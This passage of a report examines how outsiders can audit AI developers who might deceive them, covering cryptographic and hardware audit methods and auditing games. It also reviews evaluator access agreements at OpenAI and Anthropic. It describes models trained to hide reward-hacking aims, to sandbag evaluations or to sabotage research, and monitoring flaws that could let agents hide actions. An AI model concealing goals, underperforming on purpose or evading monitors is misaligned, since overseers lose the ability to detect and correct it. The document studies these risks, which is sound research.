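where *n* is the number of queries in the audit, *m* is the number of answers the company alters, *k* is the number of control queries, and *q* is the probability that the company fails to recognise a control query for what it is. Suppose the company alters 5% of its answers, so that *m*/*n* is 0.05. The formula then gives these results:

| Chance that a control query goes unrecognised (*q*) | Chance of detection with 50 control queries | Control queries needed for a 95% chance |
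|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 59 |
| 0.8 | 87% | 74 |
| 0.5 | 72% | 119 |
| 0.1 | 22% | 598 |

The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on *q*, which Godinot and colleagues assume rather than measure. They use 0.8 in a worked illustration, and their experimental detection rates fit the same value. An auditor who suspects that *q* is low can add more control queries, but each one needs an answer obtained independently of the audit, and a large batch might be easier to recognise.

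The 5% is also an assumption, and a company might need to alter far less. To hide a gap of 0.01 in a balanced audit of 400 queries, it would need to change only two answers. With 50 control queries and *q* at 0.5, the auditor would have about a 12% chance of noticing.

The known answers can come from human labelers or from queries to the public product. Hand labels are a poor fit because they record the correct answer, and an honest model sometimes gets the answer wrong. Answers from the public product avoid this problem, but the auditor then relies on a second source again. In either case, the auditor also has to trust that the control queries have stayed secret.

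### Hiding which items count

In the main proposal of the 2026 paper, the company has to answer many more items than the auditor will use and never learns which ones the auditor used. This is an oblivious audit. It relies on private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching an entry from a database without revealing to the database's owner which entry it was. With 2,000 items and an audit of 400, it would work as follows:

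1. The company and the auditor agree on a list of 2,000 candidate items.
2. The company answers all of them and sends the auditor a digest, a short code that commits the company to its answers without revealing them.
3. The auditor picks 400 items at random, adds a few control queries from the list, and sends an encrypted request for each.
4. The company's server combines each request with the whole table of answers and returns a reply that only the auditor can decrypt.
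5. The auditor checks the replies against the digest, calculates the fairness gap, and looks for altered control queries.

The digest prevents the company from changing its answers once the requests start arriving. The company is also protected, because the auditor learns no more answers than in an ordinary audit of the same size. The company doesn't have to modify its model, and the cryptography is fast. A retrieval took about a millisecond from a table of 128 kibibytes and 3.6 seconds from one of 8 gibibytes.

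A company that wants to look fair must now look fair across the whole list. The formula for control queries still applies, with the size of the list in place of *n*. Godinot and colleagues calculated detection rates for seven combinations of dataset and protected group, using a list twice as long as the audit. With 50 control queries, the chance of detection rose from 68% to 90% for race in a criminal-justice dataset, and from 20% to 36% for gender in a credit-card dataset. In a hate-speech dataset, where the smaller group made up 8% of the list, it rose from 1.5% to 2.8%, which is still too low to be of much use to an auditor.

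These gains would be smaller if the company accepted a greater risk of failing, because it would alter fewer answers. The theorem behind the gains gives a number of altered answers that is enough to pass with a chosen probability, but it does not prove that altering fewer would lead to failure. In all seven cases, the reported numbers correspond to a company that removes the entire gap from the list, although the pass mark required it to remove only half. This is why the share of altered answers doubled. The rates also fall sharply if the company can recognise control queries. For race, they fall from 68% and 90% to 13% and 25% at *q* = 0.1.

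Godinot and colleagues describe the protocol as a proof of concept and acknowledge that a company can still alter its answers across the list. The retrieval step guarantees that the auditor receives the answers the company committed to, but only the control queries test whether those answers came from the product. The auditor no longer has to keep the audit sample secret by other means, but has to trust the encryption, the software that implements it, and the choice of a representative list.

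### Tests inside protected hardware

Hardware attestation deals more directly with the link between the model tested and the model in use. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit that runs in an enclave, a sealed environment within a computer whose contents even the machine's operator should be unable to read or change. The audit has five steps:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test program and the test data.
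2. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a report of which image is running, and both the company and the auditor check it before they send anything.
3. The company uploads its encrypted model and the auditor uploads the encrypted test. Neither can see what the other has sent.
4. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record containing the score and a hash of the model, the program and the data. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes.
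5. When members of the public later use the model through an enclave, the enclave compares the model's hash with the record and stops if they differ. It also signs each answer, so a user can prove which model produced it.

The threat model assumes that the company and the auditor distrust each other and that neither controls the computer on which the test runs. An attacker may intercept and forge network traffic, or may use physical and administrative control of the computer to try to copy its memory or return it to an earlier state. The design does not protect against an attacker who blocks the service.

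The audit now depends on trust in the hardware maker, which for the prototype was Amazon Web Services. Researchers have found attacks on several secure enclave products, so the signed report identifies the software version to let users reject one with a known weakness. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest repeating the audit on hardware from different makers and letting readers decide which to believe, but a single compromised enclave could then leak the model or the test.

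The prototype tested a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on three standard benchmarks with 500 prompts each. The table gives costs per 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

| Where the test ran | Cost | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Graphics processor, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

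The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as a graphics processor. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the ordinary processor with the graphics processor and leaves out the enclave's cost. Schnabl and colleagues expected that enclaves on graphics processors could reduce the overhead to about five times.

Fitting the model into the enclave also required compressing it, and the compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, against 58.9% for the full model on a graphics processor. The design can prove that a compressed model came from a particular full model, but not that the two behave alike. A company that sells the full model would therefore have a certificate only for the compressed version.

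The signature also does not show whether the test was good, how the company trained the model, or what other models it runs. The version built for one customer would have no record, and a reader would notice the gap only if they already knew the version existed. This is one reason AAL-4 combines attestation with inspections and whistleblower bounties.

Such records could also benefit a cooperative company. They would prevent it from accidentally attaching one model's results to another or releasing the wrong version, either of which could mislead an auditor.

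### Dishonest auditors

The remedies so far assume that the auditor is honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens if one of several auditors secretly works for the company. Auditors might need to work together because none has enough suitable queries alone. For example, several hospitals could each test a medical model on their own patients. They could not share the patients' records, but they could share counts of how many people in each group received a favourable answer. No hospital could check another's counts.

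Biswas and colleagues showed, mathematically and in tests, that one dishonest auditor can shift the joint estimate enough for an unfair model to pass. In one test, 20 honest auditors examined a model with a true gap of 0.23. One dishonest auditor brought the joint estimate within the passing range after about four-fifths of the audit, and three dishonest auditors did so after about a tenth. Models already close to passing are the easiest to misrepresent.

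AAL-3 assumes that at least one auditor is honest and competent. One honest auditor may be enough if they can examine the company separately and publish their own conclusion, but even 20 may be too few if the auditors pool their figures without any safeguard.

Biswas and colleagues propose a defence in which the audit proceeds in rounds and each auditor contributes the same number of queries per round, so nobody can swamp the others with invented results. Every auditor compares each new report from a colleague with that colleague's earlier reports. If the new report differs by *S* standard deviations from what the earlier ones predict, it receives a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + *S*)², so a report three standard deviations away counts for one-sixteenth of its normal weight. The more familiar approach of discarding reports that differ from the majority would penalise an honest hospital with unusual patients,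 and the audit would be less representative without those patients.

In tests with two language models that acted as yes-or-no classifiers, the defence reduced the average error in the estimated gap by up to 78% compared with no defence. Even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, no model that was moderately or very unfair passed. Models close to the threshold were harder to protect.

These results assume that the company cannot distinguish audit queries from ordinary traffic, that dishonest auditors do not coordinate with one another, and that someone has approved every participant's identity. The tests also used one kind of dishonest auditor, who keeps adjusting the reports in response to everyone else's. Consistency over time is useful evidence of honesty, but it does not prove that a report is true. The auditors still have to trust one another to some extent, as well as whoever decides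 who may join.

### From small classifiers to frontier systems

The result about a single channel applies almost unchanged to frontier systems, because its proof does not depend on the model's size or on using fairness as the measure. The proof assumes only that the company knows the queries and what would count as a pass. An auditor with only an API and a list of test questions the company knows therefore faces the same limit in checking the water-plant claim as in checking the lending model.

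The results about changes after the audit apply only partly to frontier models. These models have far more capacity than the decision trees and small networks in the experiments, so an auditor should expect them to be hard to constrain with queries alone. But the formulas require a complete list of the people the model will judge, two known groups, and a yes-or-no answer for each person. Nobody can list every conversation a language model might have, so an auditor cannot say what share of them an audit has covered. A figure such as the 0.6 in the invented example has no obvious equivalent for the water-plant claim.

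Comparisons between channels also become harder. A language model can answer the same question differently even when nothing has changed, so a single mismatch proves little. An auditor would have to collect many answers from each channel and compare how often each kind of answer appeared. Control queries have the same problem, except in formats close to a classifier's, such as multiple-choice questions. A high value of *q* is also doubtful for frontier systems. Experiments reported by Apollo Research suggest that some models recognise when they are being tested, which would mean that test queries differ from ordinary ones in ways that software can detect.

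The oblivious audit suits a fixed list of questions better than an interactive test. The company has to answer the whole list in advance, which is impossible if each prompt depends on the previous answer or if the model works for hours with tools. A serious test of the water-plant claim would probably require both. The company also sees every candidate item, so the auditor could not keep dangerous or unpublished questions from it. Godinot and colleagues mention a stronger alternative, in which the company's model processes encrypted questions that the company cannot read, but they consider it too slow and restrictive to be practical at present.

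Protected hardware has fewer theoretical problems, since a hash works for a file of any size, and its difficulties are mostly in engineering. When Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025, enclaves on graphics processors could not spread one model across several chips, as the largest models require. AVERI's pilot with a small Gemini model in 2026 also used a single chip. Another difficulty is that the hash of the weights would stay the same if the company changed the system's instructions or removed a filter. The signed record would therefore have to cover the instructions, filters and tools as well, and the company would need a new record each time it changed any of them.

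## Experiments in which one team hides a fault and another looks for it

In an auditing game, one team plants a fault in a model or a piece of research, and a second team tries to find it without being told what it is. The organisers know what the fault is, so they can count how often auditors find it, which nobody can do in a real audit. Most researchers who run these games are studying deceptive models rather than deceptive companies. But the games are also the closest experiments to an audit of a dishonest developer, because the team that plants the fault does some of what such a developer would do.

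### The games

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues proposed auditing games as a way to test audits. They trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal that aim. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model discovered the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

People cannot play the same game twice, because they learn the answer the first time. Anthropic therefore gave the same model to AI agents and reported the results in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* in July 2025. A single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so they might do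 worse on an unfamiliar one.

Later games varied the fault, the auditors and the access. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could recognise models that deliberately underperform. Many of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and they say their set-up represents "a malicious developer seeking to fool evaluators". The dishonest water-plant developer could train its model to underperform in much the same way before an audit. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the audit that Anthropic runs on its own models before release.

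Sheshadri and colleagues built a large set of models with planted behaviours so that results would depend less on the peculiarities of one model. The newest game comes from Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, they had a human researcher carry out research projects honestly and then repeat most of them, deliberately reaching wrong conclusions.

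| Game | What the first team planted | What the auditors had | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Concealed underperformance in two of five models; harmless odd habits in three, to confuse the auditors | Weights and test transcripts, but no permission to train the models | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | The same | The same, with permission to train the models | 80 more person-hours | 2 of 5 classified correctly |
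| Treutlein and colleagues | Open sabotage of Anthropic's work in three of five models | About 2,100 test conversations produced by an automated agent, for one human to review | 2 hours | 5 of 5 classified correctly |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | One of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models, with training not to confess | An AI agent with chat access and, in most trials, one extra tool | 25,000 tokens of the agent's own output | 35.5% of attempts succeeded with chat alone, 58.0% with the best tool |
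| Shenoy and colleagues | 33 flaws across 12 of 22 research projects | Reports, code, results, logs, AI assistance and unlimited computing power | 90 minutes per audit | Auditors fully identified 17% of the flaws they could have found |

### What more access achieved

In some games, access beyond ordinary queries made a large difference. Anthropic found that tools for reading a model's internals and for searching its training data were key to winning the Marks game.

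In the first phase of the sandbagging game, the auditors relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. They said they were confident that only one of the five models should go into use, but that model was one of the two that were underperforming. In the second phase, they briefly trained models on a single correct answer to a test question. This restored the hidden ability, and the auditors' confidence that the model they had endorsed was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%.

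The second underperforming model did badly on only one kind of task, and the auditors ran out of time before training it on that task. They had correctly suspected it of sandbagging, but their confidence fell from 93% to 49%. When Taylor and colleagues did the training after the game, the model's score rose by about 35 percentage points. They believe this result would have persuaded the auditors, but warn that success by people who already know the answer is weak evidence.

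Access helped much less in AuditBench. On the models that were easiest to audit, tools that read or altered internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with more robust training against confession, the same tools lowered it by three or four points. The most successful tools used a second AI to write many varied prompts and did not use the audited model's internal activity. The auditing agent sometimes had good evidence and failed to use it. For one model that cheated on programming tests, a tool identified internal features related to programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding.

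Auditors succeeded much less often when models had learned to conceal their behaviour well. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, where no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. A deceptive developer could choose the method of concealment and would presumably not choose the easiest to detect. However, Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the auditor, and far more capable models were available by late 2026. Among the nine AI auditors that Shenoy and colleagues tried, the more capable ones generally identified more flaws.

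The human auditors in that study had extensive records of each project, including logged commands and file changes, and could rerun the code and conduct new experiments. Even so, their median suspicion rating was 54% for sabotaged projects and 40% for honest ones. If one audit of each kind is picked at random, the sabotaged project has the higher rating about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The uncertainty interval runs from 37% to 77%, so the result is consistent with guessing.

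Many of the flaws were design choices rather than false entries. In one project, the researcher never tested the condition under which the effect appeared, and one of four auditors noticed. This is close to what a selective developer does, because the records were genuine but the conclusion was wrong. In another project, four of five auditors fully identified one major flaw, but none found the other two. Overall, auditors missed 16 of the 33 flaws entirely, although each project had three to six human audits.

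AI auditors may already be better than people at finding hidden flaws. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the flaws, although it was not allowed to run experiments. The human auditors had AI help, but only from older models. The sample was too small to rule out that the difference between human and AI auditors was due to chance, and 13 flaws were not fully identified by any auditor, human or AI.

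### False alarms

An auditor could catch every bad model by flagging every model, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate. In the first phase of the sandbagging game, the auditors wrongly flagged all three honest models as sandbagging. One of these was a copy of the small model they had been using as a trusted reference, made to look larger by adding layers that did nothing. The auditors expected a model of its apparent size to do better, so they found its ordinary mistakes suspicious.

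The rules may have exaggerated this tendency, because the auditors could win only by assigning at least 90% confidence to each underperforming model. But the auditors still had difficulty when they could train the models. Training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend such training to developers mainly as a way to remove possible underperformance, which they can do without deciding whether the model was hiding anything.

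False alarms become a bigger problem when sabotage is rare. Shenoy and colleagues told their auditors that half the projects were sabotaged. At a threshold of 50% suspicion, the auditors flagged 30 of 55 audits of sabotaged projects and 17 of 49 audits of honest ones. If the same rates held where only 1% of projects were sabotaged, about 1.6% of flagged audits would be of sabotaged projects. An auditor with a similar record could hardly accuse a company publicly, though a flag might still justify a closer look.

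AuditBench gives no false-alarm rate for models without a planted behaviour, because every model in it has one. The auditing agent makes ten guesses and succeeds if any one is right. An auditor who gave a regulator ten possible faults, at most one of them real, would be much less useful than the success rate suggests.

### How much a clean assessment shows

Alexa Pan of Redwood Research argued in July 2026 that a clean assessment is informative only if the method would usually have caught a bad model, and that published games provide only weak evidence that methods meet this standard. The argument applies whether the auditor is an outsider or the developer itself.

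How much a clean result should reassure a reader depends on how often the method clears bad cases and how often it clears good ones. In Redwood's own game, auditors did not flag sabotage in 45% of audits of sabotaged projects and 65% of audits of honest ones. A reader who thought sabotage was 10% likely before a clean audit would therefore still think it about 7% likely afterward.

Anthropic's test with open saboteurs produced the best recorded result among these games, and it bears directly on an audit in actual use. The human auditor, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, estimated a probability above 97% that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company, and below 50% for both honest models. However, Treutlein and colleagues did not train the saboteurs to hide their behaviour from an audit, so the result is weak evidence about models that do hide it.

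Three models is also a very small sample. If each model is an independent test, a method that catches only 37% of such models would still catch all three about one time in 20. To show with the same confidence that a method catches at least 90%, auditors would need 29 successes in a row.

The success also depended on the human. The automated agent's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, although the other two made no effort to hide. The agent's notes on individual conversations nearly always recorded their sabotage, but this evidence got lost in summaries of thousands of conversations, many of which contained milder misbehaviour.

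Average scores can also change with how an auditor sets up the test. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) studied Petri, a program in which one AI invents a situation, a second AI responds to it, and other AIs grade the response. Anthropic used its own version of Petri in the game with the saboteurs. Slater and colleagues scored how often coding agents cheated on impossible tasks, from 1 to 10. In one pairing of auditor and target, giving the auditor a real codebase as inspiration lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3. In another, giving it records of the target's earlier tests raised the score from 1.7 to 6.1, and a short description of those tests had much of the same effect.

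The two other kinds of behaviour tested showed no consistent effect, so the scores are not always this unstable. But a low score for cheating could reflect the auditor's materials as much as the model. A developer could try several arrangements and publish only the one with the lowest score, without reporting any false numbers.

Averages can also hide which faults a method misses. Another of Anthropic's agents found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a commenter on the post objected that the misses included two they considered especially dangerous, underperformance on research and cheating on programming tests. Ten behaviours are too few to establish a pattern, but a good average detection rate is not reassuring if a method tends to miss the worst faults.

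### Handicaps on both sides

The games probably understate what auditors could do. The rules of the sandbagging game barred auditors from comparing the five models or trying to identify the public model each came from, and auditors had to work without training in the first phase. Taylor and colleagues imposed these limits to imitate an outside evaluation of a single unfamiliar model under time pressure. The test after the game suggests that an auditor with more time and fewer restrictions might well have caught the second underperforming model.

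Shenoy and colleagues gave their auditors 90 minutes for projects that had taken days or weeks, and did not pay them more for correct answers. The researcher who planted the flaws had already done each project honestly and so knew which result to avoid, but a real saboteur might not know this. When Redwood researchers tried to predict the results of six projects, only about 40% of their predictions, weighted by importance, were fully correct. Some promising methods remain untested, such as letting AI auditors run experiments or having another AI repeat the research without seeing the original results.

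These are good reasons to think auditors could do better than they did in the experiments, but weaker reasons to trust a clean result from an audit today, because real auditors often work under similar or worse conditions. The auditors who lost the sandbagging game had the full weights of every model, while most outside evaluators in 2026 had only an API.

The hiding teams had handicaps too. The sandbagging rules barred hiding teams from training models specifically to defeat tools that read internal activity. Redwood's researcher had to sabotage every project assigned for sabotage, even when no subtle method was available. A real saboteur could do honest work on those projects and wait for a better opportunity. Shenoy and colleagues found that no auditor, human or AI, identified any of the flaws from the two attacks that the researcher had expected to be hardest to detect. The auditors'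 general suspicion of those projects was no lower than usual, but with two cases the figures are very uncertain.

It is also unclear whether planted faults are easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a fault planted by narrow training may leave clearer traces inside a model than one that develops gradually. Taylor and colleagues note that a model trained directly to sandbag does not need to reason in writing about whether to underperform, which removes a possible clue. They also decline to estimate general detection rates from one team of auditors and ten models, some of which were used in a practice game.

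Comparisons between levels of access are more reliable than any single success rate. Organisers can keep the model and the hidden fault the same, change what the auditor may use, and see whether the result changes. AuditBench does this most systematically, with 16 attempts for each combination of model and tools. Such a comparison could help an auditor of the water-plant developer decide whether to ask for training access or for more time, even if nobody could say how likely the audit was to succeed.

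### The records auditors could trust

In all these games, the organisers made sure the auditors received the right model and true records. The auditors in the sandbagging game examined the same weights they had to judge, and a referee enforced the rules on both teams. Shenoy and colleagues guaranteed that the research question, its motivation and the spending limits were true, and told the auditors how much computing the project had actually used. A logging system recorded the work from the start, apart from a few accidental gaps. The researcher could mislead auditors through the work itself, but the rules did not provide for forging the record.

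A deceptive developer would not have to follow such rules. It could give auditors a weaker model and keep the stronger one undisclosed. The most effective method in the sandbagging game, training on one correct answer, would not help then, because it can only restore an ability that the tested model has and is hiding. Success in a game is therefore not evidence that an audit would work if the developer supplied false records.

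A failure in these games is more informative to an auditor than a success. Someone who cannot find a fault using accurate records is unlikely to find it using forged ones, unless the forgery itself exposes the developer. It could, because a company must keep forged records consistent with one another and with what its employees know. The games tested auditors on models and research records, but did not test interviews or whistleblowing, on which an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit would partly depend.

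To test an audit against a deceptive developer, organisers would have to let the hiding team control what it handed over. That team could substitute a model, remove runs from the logs, or brief employees to give false answers. The auditors could use compute accounts, a second source of answers or attested hardware, and the organisers could score them separately on finding the fault and noticing the deception. Goyal and colleagues tested one small part of this in a simulation where an imagined developer substituted some of a classifier's answers.

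## What auditors have been allowed to see and publish

In a real audit, no neutral party guarantees that the records are true. The auditor's agreement with the company largely determines which kinds of deception the auditor could notice and whether they can report them to anyone outside the company.

### Testing before a release

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such testing as a way to confirm or add evidence for the company's safety claims and to protect against "blind spots". The term "blind spots" assumes a cooperative developer, because it refers to problems a company has failed to see rather than problems it is hiding.

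METR (2026) ran this kind of test on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final model and to a second version without the usual guardrails. It also shared the model's raw reasoning text, a guide to setting up its coding software for tests, and updated answers to a questionnaire about its main safety claims. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR disclosed this at the top of the post.

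On these terms, METR could have noticed if OpenAI's answers denied an ability that the unguarded version then displayed. It would have had much more trouble noticing that the answers left out a model or an internal test result. Because of the approval rule, readers also can't tell what the post would have contained if METR alone had decided.

An auditor may also be unable to test the version that matters most. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the safeguards on an earlier model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity method of getting help with cyberattacks, but the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test that final configuration. OpenAI may well have been right, but the public had only the company's word that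 the fix worked, even though the institute has plenty of technical skill.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model also comes too late. It points out that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. A model that works against its developer might do the most harm inside the company, for example by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on whether the company's monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning, and an auditor can't learn either from the model's answers. Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees.

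### Two engagements inside OpenAI

Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher worked in OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for six days in all. That is at most 18 working days among the three of them. They also had to work within the limits on questions, model access and publication that Goyal and colleagues recorded.

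There was far too much material for three people to read. The investigators wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement and reliability they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, concludes that the study was not exactly complete, but the strongest evidence for this comes from the investigators' own statements.

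As an audit, the investigation was best suited to catching a false account of the incident. OpenAI had an obvious reason to play the incident down, but outsiders could check its account against a large body of internal material, which would have been difficult to forge consistently within a few weeks. Leaving something out would have been much easier, and the investigators were poorly placed to notice. They had little time to look beyond what they were given, and an AI agent that overlooks key details in a log may also overlook a gap in it. Readers therefore have to trust both OpenAI's selection of material and the agents' reading of it.

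In a separate review at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research examined the system that monitors the company's AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher. The researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but they had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

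The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Another might have let OpenAI's Codex coding agents get around security restrictions and act with all the user's permissions. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

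OpenAI received a 61-page report on the review, and the public received a broad summary in October. METR and Redwood Research had agreed to publish no more than that and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose the redactions. If the summary doesn't mention a problem, a reader cannot tell whether the evaluators found none, left it out for brevity or had to remove it.

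These two researchers had seen far more of OpenAI's systems than METR saw in its June test, but they could tell the public less about the limits on their report. Companies have a reason to require confidentiality in exchange for access. The Straits Times notes their fear that evaluators who have worked inside one company could take its secrets to a rival. But the same arrangement benefits a selective developer, which can give an evaluator access and still control most of what the public learns.

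### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

METR's October 2026 arrangement with Anthropic suggests that a company can grant deep access without keeping so much control over publication. Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access. It could not veto what METR published and could ask for redactions only on narrow grounds.

Access like this makes several kinds of deception harder. At the water-plant developer, an auditor with an employee's access might learn about the version built for one large customer from an internal message or a chance remark. Forgery would also be harder because employees use the same systems every day. The company would have to deceive many of its own staff, persuade them to take part, or secretly keep the auditors on a separate system. A small group could still hide something from nearly everyone, including the auditors.

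In November, METR published a report on how much Anthropic's use of AI speeds up its model development. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the report worried people in the field and was followed by calls for new regulation. METR can evidently publish findings about Anthropic that have political consequences, but the report is weaker evidence of what would happen if METR found something Anthropic had tried to conceal.

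Accenture, a large consulting firm, also has a role at Anthropic and does other business with the company. Even an honest firm in that position may hesitate over a harsh finding that could lose it another contract with the same company. AAL-2's limit on income from a single company would probably not address this conflict, because Accenture is so large that Anthropic could hardly be the source of most of its income. But the people who manage the Anthropic account may depend on it heavily.

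### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

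OpenAI says the assessors will receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with staff, and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training). Each assessor's access depends on its own agreement. OpenAI presents the programme partly as support for its commitments under the White House accord on AI.

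#### Apollo Research

The agreement with Apollo Research covers the most work. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. If they all work full time, that is about 500 working days, nearly 30 times the most that the Hugging Face investigators can have spent on site. They will look for models that try to subvert their own alignment or control mechanisms, or those of their successors. OpenAI has framed the assessment as a test of four claims:

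- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

These claims concern deceptive models, but checking them also requires trust in the company. The claim about internal use requires the most trust, because it is a claim that something never happened. A single missing batch of logs could contain evidence against it, and Apollo Research can examine only the logs it knows about.

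According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Apollo Research will see relevant code, datasets and the results of training runs, with the available reasoning text and the rewards the model received. It can also query intermediate checkpoints. Access is limited to agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI selects the staff whom the assessors may interview, although Apollo Research can suggest names.

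OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo Research on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. It may later ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information from a report, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo Research says in its announcement that OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. UA.News reports a similar promise about withholding material, but Mother Jones lists the grounds for withholding it without mentioning any limit on them.

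That promise matters, but it would be hard to enforce. Almost any record of how OpenAI trains its models contains intellectual property, so a selective developer could truthfully cite intellectual property when withholding an embarrassing record. Apollo Research could not judge the real motive without seeing the record. Its main protection is the right to publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Each of its two planned reports will list the questions it could not assess, and it may explain how redactions affected its conclusions.

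#### METR

METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. METR can sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts and the records of OpenAI's monitors, and it sets its own priorities within the run. Because the run was picked for its size, OpenAI had less opportunity to choose a flattering example, but the assessment will provide no direct evidence about smaller runs. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of monitoring, but have not settled what it will cover.

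In October, METR had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour, meant to establish the worst that a developer's AI agents might plausibly do. Evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. METR also wanted to analyse internal incidents and used Hugging Face as its example. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive". Under the proposal, an evaluator could follow a problem across training runs, whereas the agreement limits this first assessment to a single run.

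#### Transluce

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week pilot due to start in early December. Transluce will assess the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model exploits flaws in its scoring). Its staff will have access to a few models, including at least one for internal use only. They will also see raw reasoning text, selected tests, safety case documents and many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and they can run some tests of their own.

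OpenAI must approve each member of the team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant requests for further material. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. This could expose a developer that discloses material selectively better than a general right to complain would. If the water-plant developer refused to list all its models and the public report recorded the refusal, an insurer would know what to ask next.

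Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction could keep the most important findings from the public, since some of the gravest risks may arise before a model is released. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has formal authority over OpenAI, will receive the full report, including the findings about internal models. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee.

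#### Goodfire

Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. Its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter that this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but helping to debug models is a different service from auditing them and may give the public little information about whether OpenAI's claims are true.

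#### The terms compared

The table compares six engagements. The last column lists the kind of deception that, by the reasoning above, an auditor would have a reasonable chance of noticing under each engagement's terms.

| Engagement | Who chose the material and staff | What the company could withhold or remove | Publication and payment | Deception an auditor might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
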